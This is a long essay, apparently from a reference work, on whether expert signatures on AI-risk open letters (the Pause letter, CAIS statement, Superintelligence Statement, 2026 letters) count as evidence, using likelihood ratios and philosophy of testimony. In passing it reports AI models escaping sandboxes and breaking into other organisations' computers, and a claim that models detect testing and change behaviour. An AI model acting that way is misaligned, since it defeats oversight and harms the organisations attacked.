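# How much expert signatures on AI-risk statements count as evidence, and whether weaker signatories dilute them

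## The statements, their signatories and the question they raise

Since 2023, researchers, company executives and public figures have signed a series of short public statements warning that artificial intelligence (AI) could do severe harm. The organisers publish each statement with a list of its signatories, and press coverage tends to lead with the names. A reader usually cannot check the technical case behind the warning but can see who signed it. This raises the question of how much more probable, if at all, the signatures make the statement's claim.

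Philosophers treat this as a problem about testimony, meaning when it is reasonable to believe something because somebody else says it. Signatory lists are an awkward case because a signatory, unlike a witness in court, can't be cross-examined and has often said nothing beyond agreeing to a text that someone else wrote.

### Five statements

The earliest of the five statements is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the Pause letter, from the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. It dates from 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Its page shows 31,810 signatures and has a form for readers to add their own.

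Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, released the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which states that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in computer science, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. CAIS gives no total on the statement's page. DailyAI (2023) put the number at 350 on the day of release, but CAIS wrote only "hundreds" in its *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, so 350 is best taken as approximate.

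The Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely, and strong public support for it. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 names at launch, including Hinton and Prince Harry. The statement's own site has since shown 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the group Ekō, while the institute's index of open letters, in a version from after March 2026, gives 134,015. Growth over time is the most likely explanation for the difference, but the institute does not reconcile the two figures.

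*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) has a much narrower group of signatories, all of them employees of companies that build the most advanced AI systems. It appeared on 28 July 2026 with support from two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. The signatories warn that AI companies may soon automate AI research itself, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that work. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on launch day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The list then kept growing. The organisers' site has shown 1,171 names, and the blogger Simon Willison quotes 1,324.

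The most recent text, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), came out on 13 October. It responds to incidents in which AI models escaped from sandboxes (isolated test environments) and broke into other organisations' computers. The letter asks developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet by default. It also proposes an international body to set containment standards and keep records of failures, which would eventually be made public. The letter's own page lists 420 signatories, while dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives 463, presumably a later count. No campaign group fronts the letter as CAIS fronts its statement. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) quotes David Lie of Toronto, who helped draft the letter and is the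 nearest thing it has to a named organiser.

### Risk claims, policy requests and a missing name

The statements differ in what signatories agree to, which affects what a signature could be evidence for. The CAIS sentence comes closest to a pure assertion of risk, because it ranks a danger and proposes no particular measure. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that it stressed existential risk without calling for restrictions, whereas the Pause letter called for them and attracted no leader of an AI company apart from Elon Musk. Even the CAIS sentence is a loose factual claim, because it gives no probability or date. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it as comfortably as someone who puts it at 50%.

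The signed text of the Superintelligence Statement contains only a policy, and the dangers appear only in an introductory paragraph above it. The strength of that policy is open to argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, says in the launch release (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*) that it is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The Pause letter also makes a request, but supports it with several paragraphs on risk. *Pacing the Frontier* and the October 2026 letter each combine a warning with a request. The scientists predict that without immediate changes such break-ins will continue and become far more damaging, while the company employees warn of a loss of control and ask for preparations in case a slowdown is needed later.

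Whether someone signs a policy statement depends on more than their beliefs about AI. Someone who thinks superintelligence is very dangerous may decline to sign because they think a prohibition is unworkable. Someone else may doubt the extinction scenarios but sign because they dislike the concentration of power in a few companies. Neither decision is much evidence about the size of the risk.

Missing signatures raise the same difficulty, as Yann LeCun's absence from two of the lists shows. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton and Bengio. He had not signed the CAIS statement when techyes reported its launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta, his employer at the time, had signed. He did not sign the October 2026 letter either. CNA's *Scientists call for international body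 to oversee advanced AI* reports that he regards the recent incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as signs of an existential danger. His view partly overlaps with the letter, which acknowledges that the incidents can look like an irresponsible lapse in ordinary security practice, so his absence is weak evidence that he rejects its recommendations. A missing name can mean disagreement, dislike of the wording, a wish to stay out of politics, or that nobody asked.

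### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

Probability theory offers a precise way to say how much a signature should count. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves matters where they were. The reader's probability for the claim before seeing the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The rule that connects them, Bayes' theorem, is simplest in terms of odds (the probability for the claim divided by the probability against it):

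posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an expert has a 30% chance of signing a statement that advanced AI carries a serious risk of human extinction if the statement is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. The signature then has a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who starts with a 20% credence in the statement has prior odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Counting cases gives the same result. In 100 such cases, the statement is true in 20, and the expert signs in 6 of those. It is false in the other 80, and the expert signs in 8 of those. The statement is therefore true in 6 of the 14 cases with a signature.

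The percentages are invented, but the example illustrates some features of real lists. This expert probably won't sign in either case, but a signature would still be evidence because its strength depends only on the ratio between the chances of signing in the two cases. An enthusiast who signs 90% of the time whatever the facts provides no evidence. The reader's starting estimate also matters a great deal. A reader who begins at 1% ends at about 3%, so two people can agree on how much a signature counts as evidence and still be far apart about AI.

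If the same expert had the chance to sign and declined, the probabilities are 70% and 90%, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.78 and the reader at 20% drops to about 16%. On these numbers, one refusal moves the reader much less than one signature does. A second signature multiplies the odds by 3 again only if the second expert reached a view independently of the first. Experts who read the same papers and work in the same buildings may not have done so.

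The arithmetic is simple, but no organiser publishes the two percentages, so a reader has to estimate them from what is known about the signatories, the text and how the signatures were gathered. Most serious disagreements about signatory lists are about those estimates.

### Truth, belief and persuasion

Discussion of these statements often conflates three questions: whether the claim is true, whether the signatories believe it, and whether the list persuades anybody. The CAIS press release, for example, describes the coalition of signatories as "establishing the risk of extinction" as one of the world's most important problems. The list's existence more or less establishes that several hundred prominent people were willing to describe the risk in those terms. Concluding that the risk is real requires a further inference, and a likelihood ratio measures how strongly the signatures support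 it.

People have doubted the statements' sincerity from the start. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether the CAIS warning was a marketing ploy, given that some of the people issuing it were selling the technology. Similarly, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, LeCun called it "intellectually dishonest" for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn of the dangers while building the systems.

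If the critics are partly right, the expert in the example might also have a publicity motive that raises the chance of signing by 20 percentage points whether or not the claim is true. The expert would then have a 50% chance of signing if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The ratio falls from 3 to about 1.7, and a reader who initially gave the claim a 20% probability moves to 29% instead of 43%. A mixed motive therefore weakens the evidence without eliminating it. Proof that the expert was sincere would not settle whether the claim is true, because sincere experts are sometimes wrong.

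Even a sincere signature may reveal little about what the signatory thinks. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the newsletter writer thezvi praised *Pacing the Frontier* for wording that lets people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. He also concluded that many employees of the leading companies are "terrified" of what may come next, but the permissive wording makes that harder to infer from the list of names alone. The signatories' separate comments are more informative, and they reveal differences that the list does not. Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that he did not know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, only that somebody should have a plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that coordinating to slow down is a condition of survival. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute similarly warned that its explanations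 did not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

Persuading people is a large part of what the organisers want, but it is separate from whether the signatures are evidence of danger. Both CAIS and the Future of Life Institute say that their statements are meant to create "common knowledge" of expert concern, meaning that people know experts are worried and know that everyone else knows it too. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Common knowledge can make it easier to speak up or coordinate, even if the worry turns out to be mistaken. A statement's failure to persuade isn't evidence about the danger either. The Decoder judged that the Pause letter had no effect on the industry's pace, but the industry could have ignored it whether or not its warning was true.

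A list of signatories can also be good evidence about something other than the claim it supports. After *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo revised his probabilities for how AI development will go, and thezvi reports that he became substantially more optimistic that people will choose wisely. This was a reasonable use of the list, because over a thousand employees had just shown that they would support preparations for a slowdown. Their support bears directly on whether a slowdown could happen, but much less on whether AI is dangerous enough to need one.

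People disagree about how much signatures count as evidence of the danger itself. Some give expert signatures substantial weight because people who build and study these systems know things that outsiders cannot check. Others think only the arguments deserve weight, since a name adds nothing once a reader has fully assessed the reasons behind it. People also disagree about weaker signatories, meaning those with little or no relevant expertise, whose endorsement has a likelihood ratio near 1. Even a famous signatory may be one of them. CAIS lists Martin Hellman, a Turing laureate known for his work in cryptography, under "Other Notable Figures" rather than "AI Scientists". Some people think weaker names damage a list by making expert testimony look like a popular petition, while others think they are harmless because multiplying the odds by 1 changes nothing.

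## The case for giving expert signatures substantial weight

The case for deferring to the signatories starts from the fact that most people who read a warning about AI can't check it. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) pointed out that people can't check many of their ordinary beliefs either. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, but he didn't have the evidence for either belief. He thought such beliefs could still be rational if the believer has good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe them.

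Hardwig argues that it is rational for a layperson to rely on an expert even when the layperson has not done the research, could not do it, cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. Working the matter out alone is often less rational. People who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would end up with beliefs that are "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the training can tell whether it is sound.

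Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number. An AI researcher who signs a warning about cyberattacks, biology and loss of control presumably takes much of it on trust too.

An AI expert's access to models matters as well as their training. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that current models can tell when someone is testing them and change their behaviour in response. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* reports him saying that this came up daily in his work. Outsiders can read published test results, but they don't have that daily experience, and a signature from someone who does may convey some of what that person learned from it.

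In terms of likelihood ratios, an endorsement should raise a reader's probability for a claim if experts are more likely to endorse it when it is true than when it is false. This is hard to reconcile with Hardwig's view that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the claim and show only that the expert knows what he is talking about. Hardwig adds in a footnote that most of his argument survives if readers reject this view. He needs only the weaker premise that the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's.

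He also allows two exceptions, and AI risk seems to fall under both. First, a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Hardwig thinks such personal objections matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument directly. Second, when experts disagree, he says the layperson should suspend judgement or admit to believing on a basis that isn't rational. Geoffrey Hinton signs these warnings and Yann LeCun does not, so most readers couldn't use Hardwig's argument alone to decide whom to believe.

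### Hinton and LeCun under Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman was more hopeful in *Experts* (2001). He asked how a novice could reasonably trust one of two rival experts more than the other, and listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Hinton is a good signatory to test these on because LeCun is an obvious rival.

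A reader learns almost nothing about an expert's arguments from a signature on the CAIS statement, because the statement contains no argument. To compare arguments, the reader would have to find Hinton and LeCun debating elsewhere. Even then, many premises would be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether they are true. The novice could still notice if one expert always answered the other's evidence while the other left points unanswered. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of greater expertise, but warns that a polished speaker can give the same impression without knowing more.

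Yoshua Bengio sides with Hinton against Yann LeCun, though his agreement adds less if he and Hinton did not reach their views independently. Credentials don't favor either Hinton or LeCun, because they shared the same Turing Award. Goldman explains that credentials rest on established authorities judging that someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. The award therefore shows that both men understand neural networks extremely well, but it is much weaker evidence about which of them is right about extinction.

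Hinton and LeCun have different interests. Hinton left Google in 2023, while LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). Goldman argues that a novice who has excellent evidence of bias in one expert, none in the other, and nothing else to go on should trust the unbiased one more. He cites a 1999 study of research reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen better drugs to study, but a gap that wide is a good reason to ask who paid. Goldman's rule favours Hinton only somewhat, because LeCun's company is not the only evidence about LeCun, who is also a Turing laureate.

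Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about experts, because claims that only experts can assess today sometimes become easy for anyone to check later. Very few people can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. A forecast of human extinction can't be checked this way in time for the result to be useful. Hinton has an outstanding record of making neural networks work, but forecasting their effects on society is a different skill, and his record at it has to be examined separately.

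So interests are the easiest of the five for an outsider to use on this pair. Goldman says information about an expert's interests is often among the easier kinds to get, which may help explain why public argument about the statements so often returns to motives.

### What a costly endorsement adds

An expert who pays a price to issue a warning gives stronger evidence than one who issues it for free, because the price puts off people with weaker reasons. The table below takes the earlier example of an expert with a possible publicity motive and splits the chances of signing by reason (the numbers are again invented):

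| Reason for signing | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Deeply worried | 10% | 2% |
| Mildly worried | 20% | 8% |
| Wants the publicity | 20% | 20% |
| Any of these | 50% | 30% |

If signing requires no sacrifice, any of the three reasons is enough to sign, and the likelihood ratio is about 1.7, as before. If signing means giving up a job and a large shareholding, and only the deeply worried still sign, the ratio is 10/2, or 5. A reader who started at 20% then ends at about 56% instead of 29%. Removing the publicity seekers brings the ratio back up to 3, and also removing the mildly worried raises it to 5.

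The second step assumes that deep worry tracks the truth better than mild worry does. If 5% of experts would be deeply worried whatever the facts, because of their temperament or their friends, the ratio for an endorsement that requires a sacrifice is 1. The endorsement would prove that they were sincere, but it would not be evidence about AI. On the table's numbers, an expert's failure to make the sacrifice is also weak evidence, with a ratio of 90/98, because hardly anyone makes it in either case. So the fact that many worried employees stay in their jobs is weak evidence about whether they are right.

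Hinton made a personal sacrifice to give one of the best-known warnings. Alexander reports that Hinton left Google to raise awareness of the existential dangers of AI full-time, and that he put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 50%. He was 75 and already famous, so losing his salary was probably a smaller sacrifice than it would be for someone mid-career. The damage to his legacy may have been a larger one, since he was announcing that the technology he is known for inventing might kill everyone. He had already left Google when he signed the CAIS statement, and the signature itself required very little sacrifice.

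When Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement clause, an agreement not to criticise the company. Alexander says this "could have cost him $2 million in equity". Whether he actually lost the money makes little difference to the strength of the evidence, which depends on the loss he expected when he made the decision. His case is also unusually easy to interpret, since the money was the price of being free to criticise OpenAI. People resign for many reasons, but it is hard to think of many reasons to refuse that clause other than wanting to speak.

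Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Anthropic's employees have to stay six months before their shares vest (become theirs to keep), and Coxon left after four. He therefore gave up shares he would have started to receive two months later, not shares he already owned. Alexander thinks they were probably worth millions of dollars. Earlier researchers who left over safety, especially at Google, had typically worked at their companies for years and already had their shares. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which gave him a reason to keep quiet, but his resignation post accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of acting irresponsibly.

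But a sacrifice can also bring rewards, and Coxon's post drew well over 100 million views. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before he posted, which suggests that he expected an audience. He also told Axios that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. His sacrifice is good evidence that he believes his claim, but the claim is a judgement about where the industry is heading rather than a report of something he saw the company do.

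Several people who still worked at the leading companies publicly agreed with Coxon, which probably took some sacrifice, though less than resigning. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. It is hard to see that as marketing. Zeteo collected similar replies from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind but was unimpressed, and asked whether Anthropic employees who talk of burning their equity would really do so once the company had gone public. That is a fair question, because employees can say they would give up their equity without giving up any.

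Most people risk little by signing a statement, although employees of AI companies may risk more. Nearly a quarter of the people who had signed *Pacing the Frontier* at launch withheld their names, presumably at least some of them because they feared consequences. thezvi says in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage current employees from discussing existential risk, mostly through cultural pressure. If that is right, a named signature from a current employee should count for more than an anonymous one or one from an outsider with nothing to lose.

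### The objection from interest

None of this helps much with company leaders, who have signed warnings while keeping their jobs and shares. Alexander sets out three motives that critics attribute to them. The first is hype, on the theory that people will want to buy an AI if they think it is powerful enough to kill everyone. The second is to distract from plagiarism and water use, which get less coverage when newspapers write about extinction. The third and most popular is regulatory capture, in which a few large companies secure rules that they can meet and their competitors can't.

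In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, the former US congressman Adam Kinzinger interprets the prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI will eliminate huge swaths of human work as hype, telling investors they shouldn't miss out. He also notes how quickly Altman and Elon Musk agreed when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. In that essay, Amodei asks the companies to slow down together and to let outside evaluators work in their offices.

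Townhall's column supports the argument about capture by pointing to Amodei's call for compulsory third-party audits, a fixed cost that a large company absorbs easily and a start-up may not survive. His essay does not mention product liability, under which Anthropic would pay more if its products did more harm. The column also alleges that investors in Anthropic fund many of the safety groups now asking for regulation. Amodei names METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as a suitable evaluator. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, has said that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

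Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) repeats the charge after Anthropic went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It quotes Amodei's announcement of a second essay, in which he proposes a legal speed limit on AI systems improving themselves and says that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A six-week delay is a real disadvantage in a race, though a company might accept it if it expected its rivals to have to slow down too.

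Townhall and Hot Air are hostile to the companies, but the business interest they describe is real. The gap between the best closed American models and the best open-weight ones, which anybody can download and run, is only about four months. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, is quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic "don't have huge moats" and that many of the views about safety are "very genuinely held". People can sincerely hold a view that benefits their business. Goldman makes the same point about experts in general, that interests can distort an opinion without anybody lying.

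AI companies also have an interest in not frightening the public. Kinzinger himself blames the industry's frightening talk for much of the public backlash against data centres, and Townhall cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's share prospectus would list a backlash against AI as a risk to the business. It isn't obvious that an AI company gains on balance from telling people that its product might kill them.

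### Alexander's reply, and what it leaves open

Alexander thinks all three stories are clearly false. His first reason is that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. He also points to Hinton, Bengio and a number of people who left the companies to give warnings.

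This is a good answer to the idea that the companies made the worry up, though it doesn't quite establish "just as worried". A survey made up mostly of academics shows that concern is common outside the companies, but showing that it is equal would require a comparison with company staff. Hinton has also been independent only since 2023, when he left Google. And academics can have their own interests. Goldman warns that a whole research community may exaggerate its findings to attract funding, and people who study the dangers of AI have some reason to say the dangers are large. That suspicion applies much less to the majority of AI researchers, whose grants and careers depend on AI being useful.

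His second reason is that the company leaders held these views before they had companies. His main evidence is a 62-page record of a discussion on 27 October 2013 between Amodei, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he worried about an arms race and hoped that AI organisations could cooperate. The same year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who presented executives with the idea of a coalition of AI companies coordinating with an international body. Amodei's career in AI may have influenced him by then, but the policy that critics in 2026 call a bid for regulatory capture closely resembles one he was promoting nine years earlier, well before Anthropic had a market position to protect.

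The AI researcher David Krueger made the same point to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to the record at openparliament.ca, he called the idea that the concerns are a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false" because they go back decades. He acknowledged that chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to hype their products.

Early belief rules out the claim that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude. But the record from 2013 is equally consistent with people choosing to go into AI because they already believed in the danger. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, describes (and disputes) a version of this explanation from the computer scientist Cal Newport. Newport argues that AI leaders talk in apocalyptic terms because they come from the rationalist movement, an intellectual community that Yudkowsky founded and that took it for granted that AI would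 transform the world, rather than because they have secret evidence. A commenter under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* even said that the AI safety community "has created the AGI race", meaning the race to build AI as generally capable as people.

If this is what happened, a founder's warning is much weaker evidence. Suppose nine in ten founders of safety-minded AI companies were convinced of the danger before they started, and would go on warning about it whatever they learned afterwards. The chance of hearing a warning from such a founder is then about 90% whether or not the danger is real, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Amodei's judgement in 2013 is still some evidence, since he had reasons for it and no company to promote. But it was the opinion of a thoughtful outsider, and his present job adds less weight to it than readers might expect from a chief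 executive. His ten years inside the industry must add a little, because some believers would probably have become less worried if the evidence had been reassuring.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Each such departure leaves the remaining workforce a bit less worried on average, and the most worried people may never apply.

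Newport's argument applies much less to Hinton and Bengio. Both had worked on neural networks for decades before they began campaigning in 2023, so fear of extinction can't be what brought them into the field. When someone with long experience and a reputation tied to the technology changes their mind, that is better evidence than a founder's lifelong conviction.

thezvi has a further argument against the marketing theory: companies that wanted to spread fear would hardly discourage their own staff from talking about it. This is some evidence, but not a great deal. A company angling for favourable rules might well want its chief executive to describe the danger alongside a proposed solution, and not want its alignment lead to announce that there is no plan.

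### Sceptics with a stake

The same tests apply to people who say the danger is exaggerated. Alexander mentions LeCun only in a parenthesis, remarking that he runs a $3 billion company and isn't worried. If owning part of an AI company doesn't discredit Amodei's warnings, it alone can't discredit LeCun's reassurance. LeCun can also argue that his view predates his company, since he hadn't signed the CAIS statement in 2023. That defence is imperfect because he worked for Meta then, much as Amodei's 2017 statements are an imperfect defence for him. The point about selection also applies, because someone who thinks AI is safe will be more comfortable building it. But LeCun, like Hinton, has decades of work in the field behind his opinion.

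Jensen Huang's incentives were simpler. In the autumn of 2026, when Huang was chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train advanced AI, Singal wrote that he had more reason than anyone to oppose a panic. A slowdown in AI development would have directly reduced Nvidia's sales, whereas an AI company might at least hope to gain from one. The table's numbers can be reversed to fit his case. Suppose he had a 98% chance of playing down the danger if it was not real, and a 90% chance if it was. His reassurance would then lower a reader's estimate that the danger is real from 20% to about 19%, while a warning from him would have raised it to 56%.

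## The case for weighing the arguments and not the signatories

Hinton's career and Amodei's financial stake in AI matter only to a reader who is taking their word for something. A reader who can assess the arguments that AI is dangerous doesn't need to know who else accepts them. On this view, a list of signatories is at best a reason to look for the arguments.

### Screening off

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the reasoning in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a blog post of 14 December 2007. He imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener might give the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%. If both then present equally good technical cases, and the listener confirms the references, most of the geologist's advantage disappears. But if one physicist gives a careful argument and another gives a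 bad one, learning that they have the same credentials doesn't bring their claims any closer in credibility.

Yudkowsky explains the difference by what causes what. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to convince experts. An expert's belief is evidence because it suggests that a good argument exists somewhere. A reader who has already assessed that argument learns nothing more from the belief. With H for the claim, A for the fully assessed argument, E for the expert's endorsement and a vertical bar for "given", the principle is:

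P(H | A, E) = P(H | A)

His analogy is a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time when it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should put it at 90%, whatever the time of day. The argument screens off the expert in the same way, so someone who knows the argument learns nothing more from who made it.

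For a reader who already knows the argument A, the likelihood ratio for an endorsement E is P(E | H, A) divided by P(E | not-H, A). If the expert responds only to the argument, those two probabilities are equal and the ratio is 1. The strength of a signature as evidence therefore depends on the reader, and the same signature could have a ratio of 3 for someone who has never seen the argument and 1 for someone who has mastered it.

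People on both sides of the dispute over AI risk say something like this. Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is among the most worried. On the sceptical side, *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* calls the number of experts who hold a belief "a poor substitute for rigorous, evidence-based decision-making", because experts have the same cognitive biases as everyone else. That objection is weaker than Yudkowsky's, because shared biases are a reason to give endorsements less weight, but not to give them none.

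Screening off applies to attacks on people too. If a signatory's Turing Award doesn't strengthen an argument that the reader has fully assessed, a signatory's bad motive doesn't weaken it either. In *AI #189*, Zvi complains that opponents of AI safety have turned to attacking the people and groups involved in it. In PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called such a warning "self-serving hype". That was a reason to distrust the people giving the warning, but not to reject an argument that a reader had already checked.

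Endorsements can still help a reader decide which arguments are worth examining. *Existential Risk I Don't Get It*, a sceptic's letter on the education site DeepLearning.AI, compares fears about AI with old panics over lifts and cars. But the writer greatly respects some of the people who believe in the risk, and so feels obliged to understand it properly.

### Pinker and Alexander argue about the content

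The psychologist Steven Pinker, one of the best-known sceptics, mostly disputes the scenarios themselves. *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a 2023 comment in which he called discussions of AI as an existential threat "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, "real AI", sociology and the history of technology. He also thought they piled one dubious assumption on another.

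In September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" because they reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs. He prefers bets on predictions that people can verify. Like an audience vote, a count of signatures records how many people accepted a conclusion but not why they accepted it.

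Pinker's letter also gives his arguments. One is that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity of power that runs from animals through clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can know only what observation and experiment reveal. He also thinks the "paperclip maximiser" scenario, in which an AI sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news summary of the letter.

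Alexander replied to the point about intelligence in an open letter of his own, and he too addressed its content. He argues that the word is vague for close comparisons but usable for large ones, just as a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though size has several dimensions. He cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on benchmarks from grammar to software engineering. This is a good reply to the claim that "more intelligent" has no clear meaning, but it does not address whether a very intelligent machine would still have to wait for the results of experiments.

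Alexander also brings up Pinker's record. In 2022 the two discussed whether larger language models would manage sums that existing models failed, such as adding one trophy to two, and Alexander says Pinker guessed they would not. GPT-4 could do them. Such a prediction is relevant to Pinker's argument as well as his credibility. If a view of intelligence implied that larger models would keep failing, their success counts against that view, whoever holds it. IT之家 reports that Pinker admits he underestimated how capable language models would become.

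Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, discusses AI 2027, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Robbins (2026), in the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, reports that Pinker sees AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as a protection, and that he dismissed Alexander's estimate of the chance of extinction as "moods with decimal points". If a number from someone who has written about the subject for years is only a mood, a signature without a number can hardly be more precise. But an imprecise judgement can still have a likelihood ratio above 1, which would make it evidence of risk.

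Pinker can argue this way without accepting Yudkowsky's equation, because a person can give signatures some weight and still prefer to answer arguments. Weighing the arguments also lets him, or any reader, accept some and reject others, while a signatory has to accept or reject a whole text. IT之家 reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

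### Ball and Bender on who counts as an expert

The science writer Philip Ball made a different complaint in Prospect in October 2026. He found it odd that the resignation of a junior researcher, Jacob Coxon, had set off a panic, and was dismayed at how little anyone had questioned where Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's claims came from. The prevailing assumption, he writes, is that the people making the technology "surely … know best". His example is a BBC *Newsnight* interview in which Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance of human extinction within a decade "not unreasonable", and the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god."

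Coverage of this kind is easy to find. Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026) reassures readers that the leaders of the AI companies are "very bright people" who understand how dangerous the moment is. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) puts the standing of those who agreed with Coxon in its headline. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes the Pause letter's more than 30,000 signatories as "experts", although the letter had an open form that anyone could fill in.

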